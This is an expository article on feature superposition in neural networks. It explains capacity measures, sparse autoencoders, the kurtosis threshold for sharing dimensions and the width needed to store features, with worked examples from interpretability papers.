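# What features cost in neural networks, and whether computations divide cleanly into them

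## What a feature is and what it can cost

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation. An activation with $m$ numbers is a point in $m$-dimensional space, and $m$ is the layer's width. When the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, the numbers are called the layer's neurons.

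Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by looking at these numbers. Studying one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model.

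Interpretability researchers therefore mostly work with another unit, the feature. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "this text is in French". A layer has a limited number of dimensions and weights, so each feature presumably takes up some of them. How much it takes up depends on how we define a feature, how the network reads it back, and what unit we measure in.

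### Features as directions

In the standard picture a feature is a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. The activation $h$ is a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this input, zero if the feature is absent, and $w_i$ is its feature direction, a vector of $m$ numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is that activations in trained networks have approximately this form. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a result about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The paper also gives a reason to expect linearity. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick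 out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature stored in some other format would need more layers to read.

The hypothesis constrains only how features map to activations. The feature "is in French" may be a very complicated function of the text, and earlier layers may have done a lot of computation to produce it, but once computed, it enters the activation as one scaled vector.

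Most theory also assumes sparsity, meaning that only a small number $k$ of the $n$ features are active on any one input. This seems reasonable for ordinary data, since most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head.

### Three meanings of the word

People who agree on the formula can still mean different things by "feature". In the most demanding sense, a feature is a basic step of the algorithm the network runs, like a variable in the program one would hope to recover by decompiling the network. Adler and Shavit use the word this way in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) when they call features "fundamental computational units" of neural networks. This sense assumes there is one such algorithm to recover.

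Much experimental work on language models uses a weaker definition, in which a feature is a salient property of the input that a researcher can both read from the activation and manipulate. For example, pushing the activation along the "French" direction makes the output more French. A property can meet both conditions without being a variable in the network's own algorithm.

In theoretical work, a feature is often a number that the theorist supplies. The theorist chooses $x_1, \dots, x_n$, feeds them to a small network, and studies how the network stores them. This method does not address whether real networks contain such features.

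Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding network might rely on chemistry that nobody has worked out yet. They prefer the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that it is slightly circular. The 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the related possibility that even if a network consisted entirely of operations on basic variables, many of those variables might not correspond to any concept that a person would find interpretable.

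### Superposition and interference

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

The price is interference. Suppose a later layer reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $w_i$. It gets

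$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is the interference that other active features add to the reading when their directions overlap with $w_i$. Sparsity keeps the sum small because most of the $x_j$ are zero.

Polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse with superposition, but they can occur without it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features start on two neurons, one each, and both feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't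 change.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a set of features to be in superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and some decoder, a rule that reads feature values back from the activation, must explain nearly all of the variance of every feature in the set. The second condition is needed because a network could overlap features and lose them. Whether a set meets it depends heavily on which decoders one allows.

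### The toy autoencoder

The model from which most of this theory descends is a very small network that Elhage and colleagues trained on synthetic data. It squeezes $n$ feature values through $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to get them back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each of them. $b$ is a list of $n$ learned offsets, and the ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the data, each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance weight of feature $i$.

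With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the $m$ most important features at every level of sparsity.

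The difference comes from how the loss treats overlap. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (w_j \cdot w_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. In the linear network, the second effect means that representing more than $m$ features never helps. When $S$ is close to 1, nearly all non-empty inputs have exactly one active feature. With the ReLU restored, negative interference adds no error on these inputs. A feature whose direction has a negative dot product with the active one gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct output. A slightly negative offset $b_j$ lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. The remaining error comes from inputs where several features are active together, which sparsity makes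 rare.

This model only stores features and never computes new ones, which limits what one can infer from it about cost. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this "representational" superposition from the case where overlapping directions help with the computation itself.

Its basic version also treats features as independent, which real features aren't. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on data recording which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of encyclopedia text. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, and the autoencoder gave them similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Interference can therefore partly help reconstruction when features are correlated, though it still adds error when it is unrelated to the feature it leaks into.

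### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, which a reader can check by hand. Two independent features, each on (1) with probability $p$ and off (0) otherwise, share a single dimension. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. The decoder outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second.

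| $x_1, x_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Decoder output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder errs only when both features are on, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both. The expected total error is $2p^2$. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and always output zero for the second. This produces an error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, or $p$ on average. With $p = 0.1$, the expected error is 0.02 for sharing the dimension and 0.1 for dropping a feature. Sharing has the lower expected error for any $p$ below one half.

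This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a network that drops a feature can output the feature's average value, $p$, instead of zero. In the toy autoencoder, the offset $b$ can supply this value. The error then falls to $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at $p = 0.1$, and the break-even point moves from one half to one third, but the conclusion still holds for sparse features.

This does not hold if the decoder has to be linear. Half the variance of $h$ comes from $x_1$ and half from $x_2$, and no linear function of $h$ can separate the two, so the best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, whatever $p$ is. At $p = 0.1$ each feature has a variance of 0.09, so the unexplained halves add up to 0.09. Dropping one feature and guessing its average gives the same error, so a linear decoder gains nothing from the shared dimension. The ReLU decoder explains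 $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is about 89% at $p = 0.1$ and approaches 100% as the features get rarer. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a feature may be present even if a linear probe scores badly on it.

### Starting from the activations

So far, the features were known and the question was how a network might store them. With a trained language model, researchers can record as many activations as they like, but they don't know the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that each activation is a sparse weighted sum of unknown "ground truth" directions. They aim to learn a dictionary of directions that contains a close match for each ground truth direction.

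Their tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations of the first. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

and training minimises

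$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are their directions. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The first term of the objective is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each activation with few latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions to compensate. (The names are a trap for anyone coming from the toy model. The part that reads feature values from an activation, the decoder in the sense used above, is here the encoder.)

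The penalty shrinks the latents that should be active as well as those that shouldn't. Gao and colleagues replace it with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. TopK also lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly, and it gave better reconstructions at equal sparsity. Both versions are in current use. *Follow the Features* (2026) describes the penalty, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) adopts TopK.

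Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a language model's activations, although more powerful algorithms exist. They avoided those algorithms partly because they worried that one could recover features the model cannot access. A sparse autoencoder resembles an ordinary layer of the model, so its abilities should be similar.

Neither objective refers to the network's algorithm, or even its output. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong even when the score is good. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder of unlimited width with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to each point in the space, yet reveal no structure. Experiments are needed to determine whether the latents of real dictionaries are parts of the network.

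### Three units of cost

Shi and colleagues list seven meanings of "capacity" in this literature. Three kinds of unit matter most for the cost of features.

One cost is the share of a dimension that a feature takes up. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1, based on how much its direction overlaps with the others, and proves that the numbers for one layer sum to at most $m$. In the two-feature example, each feature takes up half a dimension.

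Another cost is network size, meaning the least width or number of parameters a network needs to store, read or compute $n$ features. Adler and Shavit measure cost this way. This cost applies to the whole collection of features, so one must divide by $n$ to get a cost per feature.

The remaining unit is the bit. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to specify it. For a sparse autoencoder, *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) adds the bits needed to transmit the latents for every activation to the bits needed to transmit the decoder. Only the bits for the latents grow with the amount of data, so with enough data they make up most of the total. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview, Sharkey suggests that sparse autoencoders already do something like searching for the description of a layer's activations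 that uses the fewest bits. One can also look for the shortest description of the weights, which specify the computation that produces those activations.

These units can't be converted into one another. By the overlap measure, each feature in the two-feature example takes up half a dimension of the layer whatever $p$ is. But rarer features need far fewer bits to transmit. An efficient code for one such feature needs about 0.47 bits per input when $p = 0.1$ and about 0.08 when $p = 0.01$.

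### Two claims

The idea that a network is a collection of features, each with its own cost, combines two claims. The first is that the network's computation is made of separate features, and the second is that their costs add up to the cost of the computation.

Researchers disagree about whether models are made up of separate features. Adler and Shavit treat this as demonstrated. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. But similar features turn up in different models, which they take as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one network.

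*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical network in which the claim fails. The network has a thousand animal features in a fifty-dimensional subspace whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the network look up facts about elephants and read the "elephant" direction. Others work out whether someone with allergies is in trouble and read the "furry" direction. Each of these features is a single number that a linear readout recovers approximately. But the activation can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, so the sum over both is twice the activation. Halving all the coefficients corrects the total, but then no coefficient equals the quantity that any part of the network reads.

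A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits respond to exactly those combinations and would be unintelligible if described only in terms of attributes. The example is invented, and Bushnaq's view that such cases are common is a guess. Still, the example shows that a network can have linear, one-dimensional features that don't form a single list summing to the activation.

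Additivity can fail even when the features are perfectly separate. In the two-feature example, each feature takes half the dimension, and these shares add up. But the error is zero when either feature is alone in the dimension and $2p^2$ when both are in it, so the error comes from the pair and can't be divided the same way. In bits, the total can instead be less than the sum of the parts. A joint code for "December" and "Christmas" is shorter than two separate codes because each word makes the other more likely.

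## The share of a dimension each feature takes

When two features share one dimension, it is natural to give each of them half. Scherlis and colleagues extend this to any set of feature directions. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes feature $i$'s own term, $\|w_i\|^4$. If $w_i$ is perpendicular to every other direction, this is the only nonzero term, so $C_i = 1$. Any overlap, positive or negative, makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A feature with a zero vector has capacity 0 by convention.

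Elhage and colleagues had already introduced the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". They project every feature direction, including $w_i$ itself, onto the line along $w_i$, add up the squared lengths of the projections, and divide $\|w_i\|^2$ by the total. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by $\|w_i\|^2$ gives $C_i$.

For directions of length 1 arranged in a regular shape, the capacity takes a line of arithmetic:

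| Arrangement | Dot products with the other features | Denominator | $C_i$ | Sum over features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair, 1 dimension | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle, 2 dimensions | −0.5, −0.5 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon, 2 dimensions | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5 | 2/5 | 2 |

These fractions turn up in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues trained their toy autoencoder with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and the capacities clustered at 1/2, 2/3, 2/5, 3/4 (a tetrahedron) and 3/8 (a twisted cube called a square antiprism). There was no cluster at 3/5, which they had expected for five features arranged as two triangular pyramids joined at the base. That double pyramid is really a triangle, whose features get 2/3 each, plus an antipodal pair perpendicular to it, whose features get 1/2 each. Guo, Liu and Gore found in *Emergent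 phases of superposition* (2026) that more frequent features occupy more space in such an autoencoder.

Shares can also be unequal because the vectors differ in length. If two vectors point in opposite directions along one dimension and have lengths 2 and 1, their capacities are 16/20 and 1/5, or 0.8 and 0.2. But a vector's length affects its capacity only relative to the lengths of the vectors it overlaps with. A tiny vector perpendicular to all the others still has capacity 1, even though the network barely represents its feature, because capacity measures how exclusively a feature occupies its direction.

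### Why the shares sum to at most the width

The capacities in the table sum to exactly the number of dimensions. In general, they can sum to less but never to more. The proof by Scherlis and colleagues starts from the $n \times n$ matrix $W^\top W$, which holds the dot product of every pair of directions. Its rank is at most $m$, so its rows all lie in a subspace of at most $m$ dimensions, within a space that has one axis per feature. If we rescale row $i$ to length 1, the square of its $i$-th entry is $C_i$.

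So $C_i$ measures how closely a particular unit vector in the subspace lines up with axis $i$. No vector in the subspace lines up with that axis better than the axis's projection onto the subspace does, so $C_i$ is at most the squared length of that projection. The squared lengths for all $n$ axes sum to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most $m$.

The squared length of the projection is useful in its own right. Statisticians call it the leverage score, and one can compute it as

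$$\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{+} w_i, \qquad F = W W^\top$$

where $F^{+}$ is the inverse of $F$, or the pseudoinverse if $F$ has none. Scherlis and colleagues offer it as an alternative definition of capacity and leave open which version is more useful in realistic models.

Both numbers also measure how well a linear readout recovers the feature. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is the fraction of the variance of $x_i$ that the simple readout $w_i \cdot h$ explains after the best rescaling, and the leverage score is the fraction that the best linear readout explains. Scherlis and colleagues suspected the result about the leverage score but had not checked it. It follows from the standard regression formula, because with variances of 1 the covariance of $x_i$ with $h$ is $w_i$ and the covariance matrix of $h$ is $F$. For the antipodal pair both numbers are 1/2, which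 is why no linear decoder could explain more than half of either feature's variance.

### How crowded each direction is

The gap between the two measures has a geometric meaning, which Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, work out from the matrix $F$, known as the frame operator. For any direction $u$ of length 1,

$$u^\top F u = \sum_j (w_j \cdot u)^2$$

This adds up how much of each feature lies along $u$, so it measures how crowded that direction is. The eigenvalues of $F$ measure the crowding along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue span an eigenspace, in which every direction is equally crowded.

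A feature can lie partly in one eigenspace and partly in another. Ivanov and colleagues record the fraction of its squared length in each, and call the result the feature's spectral measure. Write $\langle \cdot \rangle_i$ for an average weighted by these fractions, and $\lambda$ for the eigenvalue. Then

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\langle \lambda \rangle_i}, \qquad \ell_i = \|w_i\|^2 \left\langle \frac{1}{\lambda} \right\rangle_i$$

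The average of a reciprocal is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, so $C_i \le \ell_i$. The two are equal only if the feature lies entirely within one eigenspace.

Three features in two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, show both cases. The diagonal direction has crowding 2, and the direction perpendicular to it has crowding 1. The third feature lies along the diagonal, so its capacity and leverage score are both 1/2. Each of the other two has half its squared length in each eigenspace. For these features, the average crowding is 1.5, and its reciprocal gives a capacity of 2/3. The leverage score instead averages the reciprocals, 1/2 and 1, which gives 3/4. The leverage scores sum to 2, the number of dimensions, while the capacities sum to about 1.83.

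If the capacities do sum to $m$, there is no gap left for any feature, and each feature must lie in a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues prove this and show that the features then divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, the features are spread so that every direction of the subspace is equally crowded (a "tight frame"). When a group has $q$ features of equal length in $d$ dimensions, each gets $d/q$ of a dimension, which accounts for all the fractions above. The fraction doesn't identify the shape, though, since eight features at the corners of a cube also get 3/8 each. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved that matrices with full total capacity split into perpendicular blocks of this kind. The spectral version adds a way to describe single features in matrices with less than full capacity.

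To measure how much of their available capacity trained networks use, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512, and sparsity from 0 to 99%. The features' capacities summed to nearly $m$ throughout, with a slight shortfall at high sparsity.

A nearly full total capacity is weaker evidence of learned organisation at small widths, because random directions come close to it without any training. At width $m$, the squared dot product of two random directions of length 1 is $1/m$ on average, so $n$ random directions have a total capacity of about $nm/(n + m - 1)$. With 1,024 features, this is 15.8 out of 16 at the smallest width. At width 512 it is about 342 out of 512, so a nearly full total there requires a better than random arrangement.

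The shortfall also limits how many features can be spread over differently crowded directions. When $W$ has rank $m$, the shortfall equals the sum of the gaps $\ell_i - C_i$. If total capacity is 1% below $m$, the features whose capacity is at least 20% below their leverage score can account for at most 5% of the total leverage.

### How a network should divide its capacity

If the total capacity is fixed, a feature can gain capacity only if others lose some. Scherlis and colleagues look for the capacities that minimise the loss $L$, subject to each being between 0 and 1 and their sum being at most $m$. Many matrices $W$ have the same capacities, so they first find the matrix with the lowest loss for each set of capacities, then compare those losses.

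Define the marginal value of capacity for feature $i$ as $-\partial L / \partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls when the feature gets a little more. Suppose two features each have a fraction of a dimension, and the first has the higher marginal value. Moving a sliver of capacity from the second to the first then lowers the loss, so the allocation wasn't optimal. At the optimum there must be a common threshold $\tau$ such that

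$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} \le \tau & \text{if } C_i = 0 \\ = \tau & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1 \\ \ge \tau & \text{if } C_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

A feature gets nothing if even the first small fraction of a dimension is worth less than $\tau$. It gets a whole dimension, the most it can use, if the last small fraction is still worth more than $\tau$. Features between these two cases share dimensions with other features.

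Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increment of capacity adds more value than the one before, two features with equal marginal values are in an unstable position, because moving capacity from one to the other makes the next transfer more valuable. Further transfers help until a feature reaches 0 or 1. Since $m$ is a whole number, $m$ features end up with a dimension each and the rest get none.

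The rule assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss, and that each permitted set of capacities can be realised by some matrix $W$. The second assumption holds for $C_i$, since Scherlis and colleagues prove that one can divide $m$ dimensions among the features in any proportions, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension. The argument uses nothing else about the formula, so it would also work for another definition of capacity that met the same conditions. However, the rule gives no numbers until one knows how the loss depends on capacity.

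### A model in which the costs add up

Scherlis and colleagues calculate that dependence for a small network with quadratic neurons. The network must output a single number,

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. (In the toy autoencoder, importance was a weight on the error. Here it is a coefficient in the target.) Each of the $m$ neurons takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the squares and an offset $b$. Multiplying out the squares gives

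$$\tilde y = \sum_i s_i x_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_i x_j + b, \qquad s_i = \|w_i\|^2$$

A perfect network would have $s_i = v_i$ for every feature and no overlaps. This is impossible when there are fewer neurons than features of nonzero importance, so the network gets some coefficients wrong, adds products $x_i x_j$ that aren't in the target, or both.

Assume that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\kappa$ be their kurtosis, which in this case is the average of $x_i^4$. With the best offset, the expected squared error is

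$$(\kappa - 1) \sum_i (s_i - v_i)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The factor $\kappa - 1$ is the variance of $x_i^2$, so it sets how much a wrong coefficient costs. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to $s_i^2 (1/C_i - 1)$. Substituting this gives

$$L = \sum_i \left[ (\kappa - 1)(s_i - v_i)^2 + 2 s_i^2 \left( \frac{1}{C_i} - 1 \right) \right]$$

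This is the clearest known case of feature costs that add up. Each bracket contains only one feature's importance, squared length and capacity, so it no longer matters which features overlap with which. Each spurious product $x_i x_j$ comes from a pair of features, and its contribution is split equally between the two. Feature $i$'s share, summed over all its partners, depends only on $s_i$ and $C_i$. At the optimum, the features compete only through the limit on total capacity.

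### The kurtosis threshold

To find the marginal value, fix $C_i$ and choose the best squared length, which is

$$s_i = \frac{(\kappa - 1)\, v_i\, C_i}{(\kappa - 3)\, C_i + 2}$$

The marginal value of capacity is then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{s_i}{C_i}\right)^2 = 2 \left( \frac{(\kappa - 1)\, v_i}{(\kappa - 3)\, C_i + 2} \right)^2$$

On the right-hand side, $C_i$ appears only in the denominator, multiplied by $\kappa - 3$. If $\kappa$ is above 3, the marginal value falls as capacity grows, and features can share dimensions. If $\kappa$ is below 3, the marginal value rises, and the $m$ most important features get a dimension each. If $\kappa$ equals 3, the marginal value is constant.

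The number 3 comes from the expected error, where both sums have the coefficient 2 when $\kappa = 3$. The loss is then twice the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $W^\top W$ and those of the ideal matrix, which has the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best approximation of rank $m$ keeps only the $m$ largest importances. When $\kappa$ is larger, the loss weights wrong coefficients more heavily than spurious products, so it is lower when many coefficients are roughly right, even though this produces spurious products.

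The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features usually have more. Suppose a feature is active with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, and its active values come from a distribution with mean 0. The feature's kurtosis is then the kurtosis of that distribution divided by $p$. For values spread uniformly around zero, this is $1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on fewer than 60% of inputs. No distribution has a kurtosis below 1, so any feature of this kind that is active on fewer than a third of inputs is above the threshold of 3, whatever distribution its active values have.

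A distribution can have high kurtosis without being sparse. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, has a kurtosis of 6 even though its values are almost never exactly zero.

Among the features that share, the allocation rule now requires $s_i / C_i$ to be the same number. Call it $\lambda$. The capacities are

$$C_i = \frac{1}{\kappa - 3}\left( \frac{(\kappa - 1)\, v_i}{\lambda} - 2 \right)$$

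with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The value of $\lambda$ is whatever makes them sum to $m$. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least $\lambda$, and nothing if it is at most $2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$. The range in which features share therefore spans a factor of $(\kappa - 1)/2$ in importance. It vanishes at $\kappa = 3$ and widens as features get sparser. The letter $\lambda$ is no coincidence. In this model the sharing features all lie in one eigenspace of $F$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, the crowding they all put up with.

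### Six features in three dimensions

If $n = 6$, $m = 3$, $\kappa = 9$ (as for uniform values that are active on 20% of inputs) and all the importances are 1, then $\lambda = 1.6$ and every feature gets half a dimension. The squared lengths are 0.8 instead of the ideal 1, because shorter vectors overlap less.

Each feature adds $8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.32$ to the loss for its wrong coefficient and $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$ for spurious products, so the total for six features is 9.6. If the network instead represented three features with one dimension each and dropped the other three, each dropped feature would add 8, for a total of 24.

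For other values of $\kappa$, sharing equally gives a loss of $12(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, and dropping three features gives a loss of $3(\kappa - 1)$. The two are equal at $\kappa = 3$. For dense uniform features, with $\kappa = 1.8$, the loss is about 3.4 from sharing and 2.4 from dropping, so dropping becomes the better choice.

Now change the importance of one feature and leave the other five at 1, still with $\kappa = 9$:

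| Importance of the first feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 1.82 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

At an importance of 1.5, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.73, and the other five features lose capacity although nothing about them has changed. So even here, where the loss is a plain sum, the share of a dimension each feature takes depends on what else the layer has to represent.

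Once the first feature's importance exceeds 1.82, it has a dimension to itself, and raising its importance doesn't reduce the others' shares any further. The others split the remaining two dimensions equally, each getting a fifth of them.

### Which results carry over to other networks

The bound on total capacity follows from linear algebra and holds for any matrix of feature directions. The rule of equal marginal values holds wherever its two assumptions do. The separation into one term per feature, the threshold at exactly 3 and the numbers in the last table are specific to the quadratic model with independent features.

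Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of their network with ReLU neurons and with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and found the same overall pattern as with neurons that square their input. When features were dense, a feature's capacity jumped from 0 to 1 as its importance grew, and when they were sparse, it rose gradually.

In the sparse regime, by contrast, a feature's capacity in the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues stayed close to 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair, over a wide range of importances. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, whereas in the quadratic model such a feature always gets its own dimension.

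This fits with a difference in geometry. In the quadratic model, all the features that share lie in one large block, where capacity can be divided in any proportions. Within a block, squared length has to be proportional to capacity, but the quadratic loss leads to that proportion anyway. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's loss doesn't, and that the autoencoder benefits from many small blocks because lengths in different blocks can be set independently. But the capacities in each block must sum to a whole number, so a pair of features on one dimension has exactly one dimension to divide. Small blocks are better for interpretability, since one can choose axes so that each mixes only a few features.

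Another reason not to expect the additive formula in a ReLU network is that capacity depends on squared overlaps and so ignores their sign. In the earlier example, two on-or-off features share one dimension. If their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, a ReLU decoder recovers both well when they are rare. If both directions are $+1$, the activation is $x_1 + x_2$, so you can't tell from a value of 1 which feature is on, and no decoder can explain more than half of the variance. Both arrangements have the same lengths, and every capacity is 1/2. A loss that depended only on lengths and capacities would therefore be the same for both, even though the first arrangement allows far better recovery.

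### What the measure leaves out

As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity doesn't specify a decoder or how accurately one could reconstruct the feature. It also doesn't reflect which features occur together. Two features that never appear on the same input can share a dimension with almost no interference if the decoder is suitable, while two that often appear together may interfere badly. Both pairs have the same capacities if their directions are the same.

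A more practical problem is that computing any feature's share requires the full list of features. Omitting one member of an antipodal pair raises the other's capacity from 1/2 to 1, and listing an isolated feature twice under different names gives each entry 1/2. The formula also gives no basis for choosing between lists. Bushnaq's hypothetical network stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space of attributes. The animals average at most a twentieth of a dimension each if one lists only animals, while each attribute has a whole dimension if one lists only the fifty attributes and their directions are perpendicular.

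In the models above, the researcher supplies the list of features, but for a trained network that list is usually unknown. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) gives this as a reason not to treat the measure as a conclusive test of feature quality. It also compares four-layer networks trained on 100 and on 20,000 examples, and finds no strong correlation between the capacities and how well a network generalises.

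Even with the right list of features, capacity describes only how a layer stores them. The formula includes the matrix that writes features into the activation, but not the later weights that read them. A feature can therefore have a dimension to itself and still have no effect on the output, if every later weight that could read it is zero.

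## The width and parameters needed to store, read and compute features

A later layer that uses a feature has to read it and usually combine it with others. Reading and combining features both take more width than storing them, and how much more depends on how success is defined. Shi and colleagues observe that seemingly conflicting bounds on width often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors.

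The features in this section are numbers that a theorist supplies. Most of the theorems give a width only up to a constant factor, so a width "of order $\log n$" means $\log n$ times a constant that may be large.

### Storage

Storage is cheap because nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard calculation to show this. Suppose every entry of every feature direction is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, and a coin flip decides the sign. The dot product of two directions is then an average of $m$ random signs, and its size exceeds $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Since there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, some choice of signs keeps all the dot products within $\mu$ if

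$$m \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\mu^2}$$

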